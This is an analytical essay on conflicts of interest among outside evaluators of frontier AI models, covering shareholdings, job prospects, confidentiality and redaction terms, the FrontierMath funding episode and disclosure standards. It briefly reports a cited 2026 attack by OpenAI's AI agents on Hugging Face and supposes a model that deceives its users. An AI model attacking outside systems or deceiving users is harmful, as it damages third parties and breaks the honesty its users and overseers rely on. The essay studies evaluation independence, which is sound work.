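Suppose an evaluator owns shares worth $2 million in the company whose model she is testing. She expects that a damaging report would reduce the company's value by 0.5%. Publishing it would cost her $10,000:

cost = value of the holding × expected fall = $2,000,000 × 0.005 = $10,000

The cost rises in proportion to both numbers.

| Value of the holding | Cost if the price falls 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
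|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50 | $250 | $2,500 |
| $2 million | $2,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| $20 million | $20,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |

If she thinks there is only a one in four chance that the report will affect the price, her expected cost falls from $10,000 to $2,500. A 0.5% fall is probably too high an estimate for most reports. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so a fall of that size would reduce its value by $7.5 billion. A report that delayed a major release or led to new regulation might cause a fall that large, but a routine one wouldn't.

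The loss is also small compared with ordinary changes in the share price. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, so someone who held $2 million in shares would have lost $170,000. She might hardly notice losing another $10,000, and she would risk her reputation if anyone caught her softening a report to avoid that loss. The calculation is more useful for comparing ties than for predicting who will be biased.

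It also needs adjusting for options. Suppose the share price is $83 and the evaluator could make $2 million by using her options today. If they let her buy shares at $2.91, a 0.5% fall in the share price costs her about $10,400, roughly what a shareholder with $2 million in shares would lose. If she joined late and her options let her buy shares at $80, each is worth only $3, so the same fall, about 42 cents a share, costs her about 14% of their value, or about $277,000. A declaration that gave only the value of the options would not show this difference.

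Her motive also depends on whether she can sell her shares before the report comes out. If she sells them all before accepting the assignment, she loses nothing from the report. Selling after seeing bad results would save her the same amount, but if the company is listed, this would generally be insider trading. If a lock-up lets her sell only a tenth of her shares, she still has $9,000 to lose.

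An evaluator who holds shares in a private company may worry more about being allowed to sell them than about their price. OpenAI told one person who refused to sign its exit agreement that it would exclude him from future share sales. Suppose the evaluator holds $2 million in shares, sees a 5% chance that the company would exclude her from sales after a harsh report, and values shares she can't sell at half as much. Her expected loss is 5% of $1 million, or $50,000, which is five times the loss from the fall in price.

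Shares in a rival company can create the opposite motive. A former Anthropic employee who still owns Anthropic shares and tests an OpenAI model might gain from a damaging report, because customers could switch to Anthropic.

### Past holdings and future jobs

Selling shares, as Beth Barnes of METR did, removes this motive. A former shareholder may still feel grateful to the company that made her rich, but her gratitude doesn't grow with the company's value.

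The hope of a future job can be a stronger motive than shares. Suppose an evaluator thinks she has a 10% chance of being hired by the company she is testing, and that the job would be worth $3 million more to her than her current one. If a harsh report would cut that chance to 8%, it would cost her $60,000 in expectation, six times the loss on $2 million of shares. A harsh report could also raise her chance, because a company might be keener to hire someone who finds serious flaws in its model.

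An evaluator who hopes to work for an AI company can't sell that hope as she could sell shares, and it is hard to write a rule that would make her declare it. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks its outside advisers to list current and past financial interests, as well as any they are negotiating. This would cover talks about a job, but not an adviser's plan to apply for one next year.

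### Whether experts with financial ties judge more favourably

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have spent decades comparing company-funded studies with others. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers making this comparison for drugs and medical devices. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

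Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results on whether a treatment worked 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). So if half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would. The evidence on harmful side effects came from only four papers and was too imprecise to show whether sponsored studies differed from others.

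The sponsored studies didn't look worse on the usual measures of quality. They more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. The review graded its evidence as moderate for the finding on results and low for the one on conclusions, though Lisa Bero, its senior author, called the evidence "definitive" in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

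More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the trials that the paper classed as funded only by industry, and in 80.1% of those with mixed funding.

Research on narrower fields is less consistent. In surgery, five of eleven studies found a link between industry sponsorship and positive results, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. A review of 67 trials of infant formula additives, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, found no statistically significant link. But 80% of the industry-funded trials (32 of 40) had positive conclusions, compared with 64% of the trials with other declared funding (7 of 11).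 The ratio between these rates is about 1.26, close to what Lundh and colleagues found. With only eleven trials in one group, the review could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

These studies concern who paid for the research, which resembles a company paying for its own evaluation. An evaluator who owns shares is more like the outside experts who advise the FDA on whether to approve drugs.

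Lurie and colleagues examined transcripts of 221 meetings of these advisers from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting adviser declared a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of appearances by committee members ended in recusal. To see whether advisers with ties voted differently, the researchers used 76 meetings that had a yes-or-no vote on a specific drug. They compared votes within each meeting, excluding unanimous votes and meetings where nobody had a tie.

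Advisers with any tie were 1.10 times as likely as their colleagues to vote for the drug (1.03 to 1.17). Those with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely (1.12 to 1.28). For ties to the drug's own maker, the ratio was 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39), but this estimate came from 11 meetings and is too imprecise to show whether those advisers were more or less likely to vote for the drug. Leaving out everyone with a tie would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it wouldn't have changed the majority at any of them.

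Lurie and colleagues wrote that a ratio of 1.10 means each person with a tie makes the meeting 10% more likely to favour the drug. This overstates their finding, because the ratio describes how individuals voted, not what the committee decided. They were also from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure rules, so they had a side in the argument, although their data include results that don't support that side.

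Financial ties may sometimes change a committee's decision. Lurie and colleagues cite a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which was not part of their own sample. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts of interest. If only the advisers without conflicts had voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

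A much larger study, Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers between 1997 and 2011 and separated advisers by how many companies they had ties to. Advisers with a financial interest only in the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug, compared with advisers who had no ties. Those with interests in both the maker and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, which was not a statistically significant difference. Advisers who sat on an advisory board only for the maker had 4.97 times the odds.

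A change in odds can sound larger than the change in probability. If an adviser without ties has a 50% chance of voting for a drug, multiplying the odds by 1.49 raises that chance to about 60%, and multiplying them by 4.97 raises it to about 83%. Pham-Kanter gave similar figures at a later panel, saying that an advisory role or an ownership stake raised the chance "from 50% to 85%", according to AJMC, a trade publication. The difference between 1.49 and 1.16 is less certain, because a non-significant result doesn't prove that ties to several companies are harmless.

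A paper covered by RAPS, an association for people who work in regulation, disputed that these ties affect committees' decisions. The literature is still fairly small. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review whose search ran to November 2024, found 18 studies, which reported conflicts among voting members at 15% to over 70% of meetings.

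Members of the public who speak at these meetings show a similar pattern. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, studied 1,481 testimonies given over nine years and found that 43% came from speakers who disclosed a conflict of interest, according to PharmaVoice. HealthDay reported that those speakers were 11% more likely to recommend approval than speakers who disclosed none. But the FDA only encourages members of the public to disclose, so the speakers who disclosed no conflict probably included some with ties.

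### Why this doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind

Companies choose whom to pay. A drug company looking for advisers will probably invite doctors who already like its drug and would have voted for it without the money. It may also sponsor trials of the drugs most likely to work. Either practice would produce a link between money and favourable judgements even if the money changed nobody's opinion.

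Money alone does not easily explain the votes that Lurie and colleagues studied. An adviser with shares in a competitor has a financial reason to want the drug to fail, yet advisers with ties to competitors were more likely to vote for it. The researchers suggest that any tie may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to the industry. FDA screening may also have removed some of the worst conflicts with the drug's own maker.

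The Cochrane review provides better evidence of distortion. Conclusions fit the results less well in company-sponsored studies, which we wouldn't expect if companies were only sponsoring better drugs and so getting better results. This suggests that somebody involved in the sponsored studies presented the results too favorably, though the finding comes from only six papers. It also doesn't show whether the researchers' own finances played a role, because a sponsor can influence the wording directly.

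Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same experts before and after they acquire a tie. The answer would affect the choice of remedy. If owning shares makes evaluators lenient, selling the shares should help. If lenient evaluators are more likely to have worked for the company and so to own its shares, selling the shares won't change their judgement, but knowing about the shares would still help readers predict it.

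### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

The gap between results and conclusions is a worrying precedent for AI evaluation, because evaluators may have to summarise hundreds of test runs in a few sentences.

Pham-Kanter's distinction between advisers tied only to a drug's maker and advisers tied to several firms may also be useful. An evaluator who used to work at OpenAI and holds only its shares is similar to the first group, while METR, which works with several competing companies, is more like the second. The comparison is loose, because METR's tie is mainly access and the advisers' ties were financial. But it is a reason for a declaration to name every company an evaluator has a tie to, including competitors of the one under test.

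Only 30% of the investments that FDA advisers declared between 2001 and 2004 were above $25,000, and only 19% of their consulting arrangements were above $10,000. The FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. An evaluator with $2 million of shares holds 20 times that limit, so these studies include almost nobody with a comparable stake.

A bigger holding creates a bigger motive, but not necessarily proportionally more bias. The research that the National Academies cite suggests that even small gifts can influence people, and somebody who has already sold $8 million of shares may not care much about another $10,000. We can't tell from the medical evidence which of these effects matters more for very large holdings.

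In the study by Lurie and colleagues, removing advisers with ties never changed a majority, but this result is also less reassuring for AI. The typical meeting had about nine committee members and four voting consultants, so the others could usually outvote anyone who was biased. But a single team often evaluates an AI model, with no one to outvote it if it is biased.

Nobody seems to have tested AI evaluators in the same way, although an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give the same test runs to evaluators with and without shares in a company, and tell a random half of each group that the company built the model. If the shareholders gave milder scores only when they knew whose model it was, general leniency could not explain the difference. The cause might still be loyalty to the company rather than money, so it would help to include former employees who have sold all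 their shares.

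## Confidentiality agreements and what can be said about them

Companies seldom show anyone an unreleased model without a confidentiality agreement, so even evaluators with no other tie to AI companies tend to have signed one. These agreements are much harder to avoid than shares, which an evaluator can sell, or a promise not to criticise a former employer, which she can ask the employer to release her from.

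### Why evaluators sign them

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company doesn't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show this material to outside evaluators, who share evidence and conclusions with the public.

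Evaluators could avoid these agreements by waiting until a model is on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this would be too late for some of the worst risks, which arise while a company is still using a model internally. Apollo gives the example of the 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development.

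Unlike a non-disparagement agreement, an NDA leaves an evaluator free to disagree with the company in public. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had promised not to criticise Anthropic might have hesitated to publish that.

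Confidentiality can still discourage general comments about a company. In a February note on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) quoted its instructions to staff. Staff may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information, and may point out, for example, that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task, because listeners could use these to guess what METR has seen. The instructions restrict praise as much as criticism, but they keep some of the best-informed people out of public arguments about which company is ahead or careless.

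### Secret facts and secret ties

A contract can keep facts secret, such as how a company trained its model or where its security is weak. It can also keep the tie itself secret, including who signed the contract and who paid. OpenAI's old exit agreements did this by forbidding departing employees to mention the agreements.

People can usually disclose a contractual tie to an AI company without revealing confidential information. The main exception is an unreleased model, because disclosing that METR is testing something for a company would reveal that the company has a model to test. METR therefore gives each such model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and tells only the researchers directly involved which company built it. Staff also must not confirm that METR *lacks* access to a model, since outsiders could then work out by elimination which models it does have.

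This reason for secrecy usually ends when the company announces the model. After that, hiding who commissioned the test keeps very little useful information from competitors.

### FrontierMath

The best-known case of a secret tie in AI testing concerns FrontierMath, a set of original and very difficult mathematics problems used as a benchmark for comparing models. The research institute Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians and introduced it in November 2024. The paper describing it didn't mention that OpenAI had funded the work.

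On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the paper. Many people learned of the connection only in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch, writing on LessWrong as "Meemi", complained that contributors hadn't known about it. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access to the benchmark. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

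Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied on LessWrong that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the funding or OpenAI's access to much of the data until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was paying, but it hadn't done so systematically or named the company.

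OpenAI's access mattered because a model that has trained on a test's answers will get a misleadingly high score. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote that the company hadn't trained on them, and had downloaded the benchmark only long after finalizing the training data for o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the result until it had evaluated the model itself.

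Epoch then published the main terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch would hold back to check for cheating. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors more clearly, from the outset, who was paying and who would see their work. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems, so this result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

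Keeping the problems secret protected the test for everybody, since any developer could have trained on published ones. Hiding the funder did not protect the test, and it kept the mathematicians from making an informed choice about taking part. It also kept readers of the first paper from asking what OpenAI could see. The December acknowledgement helped later readers but came too late for people who had already written their problems.

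### Who may redact, delay or veto

Evaluators have gained stronger publication rights since their first agreements with AI companies. METR ran its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude entirely under NDAs and had no right to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. METR didn't want people to call these tests audits.

By 2026 confidentiality terms varied widely, sometimes within one company. On October 20, METR published a short review of a section of Anthropic's August risk report that covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it. They added that Anthropic had removed nothing and that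 they hadn't changed any conclusions in response to its comments.

That review began before Anthropic announced new terms on October 15. Six METR staff now have almost the same access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

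In October, METR also published its principles for these arrangements in *Our approach to working with AI companies*. It wants to be able to tell readers whether a company used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR had the right to disclose both in its work at Anthropic.

OpenAI named its first four embedded evaluators on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of Apollo's arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's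 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the deal.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar redaction terms and one further restriction. Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can publish results only on released models.

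| Evaluation | What the company may redact | What else it can keep out of public view | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October 20 review for Anthropic | Any part | The whole review | That Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR inside Anthropic | Non-public information | Nothing further; Anthropic has no veto | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
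| Apollo inside OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Employees' remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

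Apollo's terms may be only slightly stricter on the company in practice than METR's, even though they rule out redactions made for a bad motive. Almost any embarrassing finding about an unreleased model rests on confidential information, so a company that wants to remove the evidence will usually have a permitted reason. The evaluator's right to tell readers how the redactions affected her conclusions is probably the better protection.

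The restriction on internal-only models is harder to defend. Apollo argues for embedding evaluators mainly because serious problems can arise before release. If Transluce finds one in a model that OpenAI never releases, it can't publish the result. Transluce will still give an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI can't hide the finding completely. Transluce can also bring the committee disputes over redactions or access.

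Companies may also want to delay publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods", and Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company had already asked for time to fix problems before findings were published. Computer security researchers usually give software makers similar notice of a vulnerability before telling the public. A delay makes sense if publication would help attackers, but it makes less sense if the finding is that a model deceives its users, who could protect themselves by using it less. If the delay ran past the model's release, those users would be uninformed when they most need to know.

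Another constraint is that Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This protects OpenAI from mistaken or careless remarks, but it also lets the company decide whether Apollo can publish an employee's warning that Apollo can't verify independently. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must tell the company before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This may well deter employees who have something awkward to report.

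Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

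### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

In November 2026 METR published the results of its first long stay inside an AI company. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It concluded, with considerable uncertainty, that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

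METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been removed.

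Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it also explains why the redactions removed so much of METR's case. In a study of how fast a company's research is moving, the figures that would help a competitor are often the ones that show the speed. By contrast, a rule against helping competitors might remove only a few technical details from an evaluation of cyberattack safeguards.

Readers can't easily correct for redactions by looking at the evidence that remains. Suppose an evaluator has six pieces of evidence suggesting danger and four suggesting safety, and the company removes five of the six for commercial reasons. Readers will then see four pieces for safety and one for danger. The evaluator's published conclusion corrects that impression, but only for readers who trust her judgement.

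Outsiders would have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about it. Another expert might have read the same figures differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration was stronger than the public one. That could be right, but a sceptic could equally say that outsiders most need to see the evidence that is ambiguous.

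Access under an NDA still let METR give the public a correction it couldn't have made from Anthropic's public report alone. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, which METR read, Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

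The redaction statement in METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report sounds much more reassuring, but it covered less than it might seem to. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. However, METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details that went unmentioned. Each company could also have left the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part for a while and withdrew after a bad result.

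METR disclosed these conditions itself and gave an unusually frank account of how its need for good relations with the companies had affected the work. It had set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stood by its conclusions. No contract required most of this restraint, so a declaration that listed only the terms of the NDA would have omitted it.

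The two redaction statements do not show that Anthropic behaved worse in November than the four companies had in the spring, because a company that shows evaluators more secrets will have more to redact. The November statement also makes clear how much readers are missing.

Six weeks before the November report, METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argued for a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra wrote that outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on the difficult judgement calls. Publishing the evidence would make it harder for companies to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators, though Cotra accepted that redactions make perfect transparency impossible.

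### What an evaluator can say without revealing a secret

Most of what readers need to know about a confidentiality agreement isn't itself confidential, at least once the model is public. An evaluator can normally disclose:

- **The other party.** Readers need the name of the company, and of anyone else who paid for the work or received the data. This would have answered the main complaint about FrontierMath.
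- **The dates.** They show whether the evaluator saw the model before or after its release, and whether the agreement still binds her.
- **The subject matter.** Broad categories are enough. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR listed the kinds of non-public evidence on which Anthropic had based the report, including internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of model use inside the company. METR added that it had seen some of this evidence through other collaborations.
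- **Rights of review.** The company may have read a draft, suggested corrections, or had the power to block publication. Readers should know about a veto even if the company didn't use it, because an evaluator who expects one may write more cautiously.
- **Rights to redact.** The grounds matter as well as the existence of the right, since "security details" covers much less than "any non-public information".
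- **The effect on the conclusions.** An evaluator can state whether the company removed anything and whether her findings depend on it. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, its staff member Lucas Sato listed the redactions by type, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and repeated that they hadn't affected the conclusions.

A short note can disclose all this. For example, an evaluator could write, "We tested this model for its developer from March 3 to April 28, under an agreement that keeps its training methods and security confidential. The developer read a draft and could remove confidential information, but it couldn't block publication. It removed two passages, one of which contained evidence for our conclusion about cyberattacks." A competitor would learn almost nothing from this, and readers would know to treat the conclusion about cyberattacks with more caution.

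Naming the company may reveal an unreleased product, in which case the evaluator can wait to name it until the model is public. A precise description of a redaction may reveal what it hides, so she can use a broader category instead. If even the category is sensitive, she can still state that she has left out something important.

She has to secure these rights before she signs. Epoch accepted a contract that kept OpenAI's funding secret, and when it later wanted to tell its contributors, it needed OpenAI's permission.

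## What evaluators declare today

Evaluators of frontier AI mostly write their own rules on conflicts of interest. The rules focus on money, so they can easily miss a former employee's promise not to criticise a company, or an evaluator's marriage to someone who helps run it.

### Rules that evaluators set themselves

Apollo Research charges AI companies for its evaluations. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, as people in established industries do, at least until the field finds a better way to fund them. Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on the result. Outside its contracts, it takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also excludes staff from evaluating any company in which they have a financial interest.

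Apollo's rule on staff interests requires recusal. A researcher with OpenAI shares can keep them as long as she doesn't evaluate OpenAI, but Apollo doesn't promise to tell readers that she stepped aside. If she has sold her shares but once promised OpenAI not to criticise it, she has no obvious financial interest, so the published rules would let her evaluate OpenAI without mentioning the promise.

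A rule about financial interests can also miss people with a difficult history at a company. Apollo Research lists Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, on its board of directors. Readers of Apollo's work on OpenAI might want to know this, whether it reassures them or makes them suspect hostility.

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates, but it accepts free use of their models. Its website promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. The website's summary does not specifically mention company shares, and the details are in a separate policy.

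METR's promise is broader than Apollo's rule because it isn't limited to financial interests. It could cover an evaluator who has agreed not to criticise OpenAI, provided METR regards that as a conflict. But METR promises to disclose only the conflicts it hasn't mitigated, so readers may never hear about those it believes it has resolved. If an evaluator sold her shares last month, METR could reasonably consider the conflict resolved, but a sceptical reader might still want to know where she used to work.

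METR's (2026) summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 begins with a "note on independence", which discloses that METR worked without pay and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. The note does not cover the past jobs of the people who ran the tests.

Refusing cash may not make METR more independent than Apollo. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small, and that regular contracts with one company can make them too reliant on it. Free model use can create the same reliance. Suppose one evaluator earns $3 million a year in fees from a company, and another gets free model use that would otherwise cost it $3 million a year. If the company ends either arrangement, the evaluator has to find $3 million a year to carry on as before.

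AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It does accept credits for using the models of six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for its audit of DeepMind.

Anthropic pays one of its embedded evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It also said in that announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

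A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, so it may meet that standard where a small firm with the same contract would not. But Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. A report that frightened those businesses might cost it more than losing Anthropic's contract.

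Anthropic's equity criterion requires shareholders to sell or recuse themselves, and selling can take years. Barnes, of METR, wrote that she would have sold her OpenAI equity before 2023 if she could have. OpenAI would not let her donate it or give it to another employee, so in September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of it. A strict ban on equity would have kept her from evaluating OpenAI's models until she could sell. People who leave Anthropic this winter may face a similar delay because of the lock-up on its shares, and would then have to recuse themselves until they can sell.

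The equity criterion concerns shares in the company under evaluation, so by itself it wouldn't stop an Anthropic shareholder from evaluating OpenAI.

The table compares these rules with AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators share.

| Rule | If an evaluator owns shares | Money from the company | Would readers learn of a promise not to criticise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Recusal | Market-rate fees, but no other grants or investments | No |
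| METR | Mitigation if possible, otherwise disclosure | No payment; free model use allowed | Only if METR treats the promise as an unmitigated conflict |
| Anthropic's criterion | Divestment or recusal | No financial dependence | No |
| AEF-1 | Disclosure | No financial control by the company | Perhaps, under a general duty to disclose conflicts |

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In an open letter about embedded evaluators, it urged frontier companies to rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that many of the forum's members meet that description. He notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was also a founding adviser at Transluce, and that Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, used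 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

The AEF-1 standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. METR uses the checklist, and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, says it also follows the standard. Under AEF-1, an evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and must not be controlled, organisationally or financially, by the company whose system it tests.

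One question on the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that this covers only current jobs. Someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past too. PNAS, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

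Bak-Coleman gives two examples of past work that a question like PNAS's would probably have revealed. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his former job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

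Bak-Coleman found the information on both men's personal websites, so neither was hiding it. He also doesn't show that their history affected the results. But readers who wanted to know about such ties would have to look up every contributor, and few will do that for a long report.

In a third example, one of the people who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's report, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks even though no question on the checklist covered them. The disclosure matters because the hope of a job can sway an evaluator more than owning shares, but recusal would have been a stronger remedy.

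The rule on control has a similar gap. It stops OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that tests OpenAI's models, but doesn't explicitly stop Anthropic from controlling that evaluator. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI's models. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

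American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie to a company, including a maker of a competing drug or device, may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. AI evaluators could do the same. A researcher who knows OpenAI's systems well from working there could help design the tests, while colleagues without that tie score the ambiguous runs and write the conclusions.

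Bak-Coleman also invents a case in which no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of an evaluator's ties to an AI company. A man co-founds the company with his sister, with money from their father. He gives her his shares and starts an evaluation group, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

An evaluator in that position would still have to mention these ties, because AEF-1 has a general duty to disclose potential conflicts. But people have to recognise their own conflicts before they can report them, and specific questions make this easier. The forum could ask about jobs and consulting in the past four years, discussions about future jobs, and agreements not to criticise an AI company. These questions would add perhaps half a page to the existing 19 pages.

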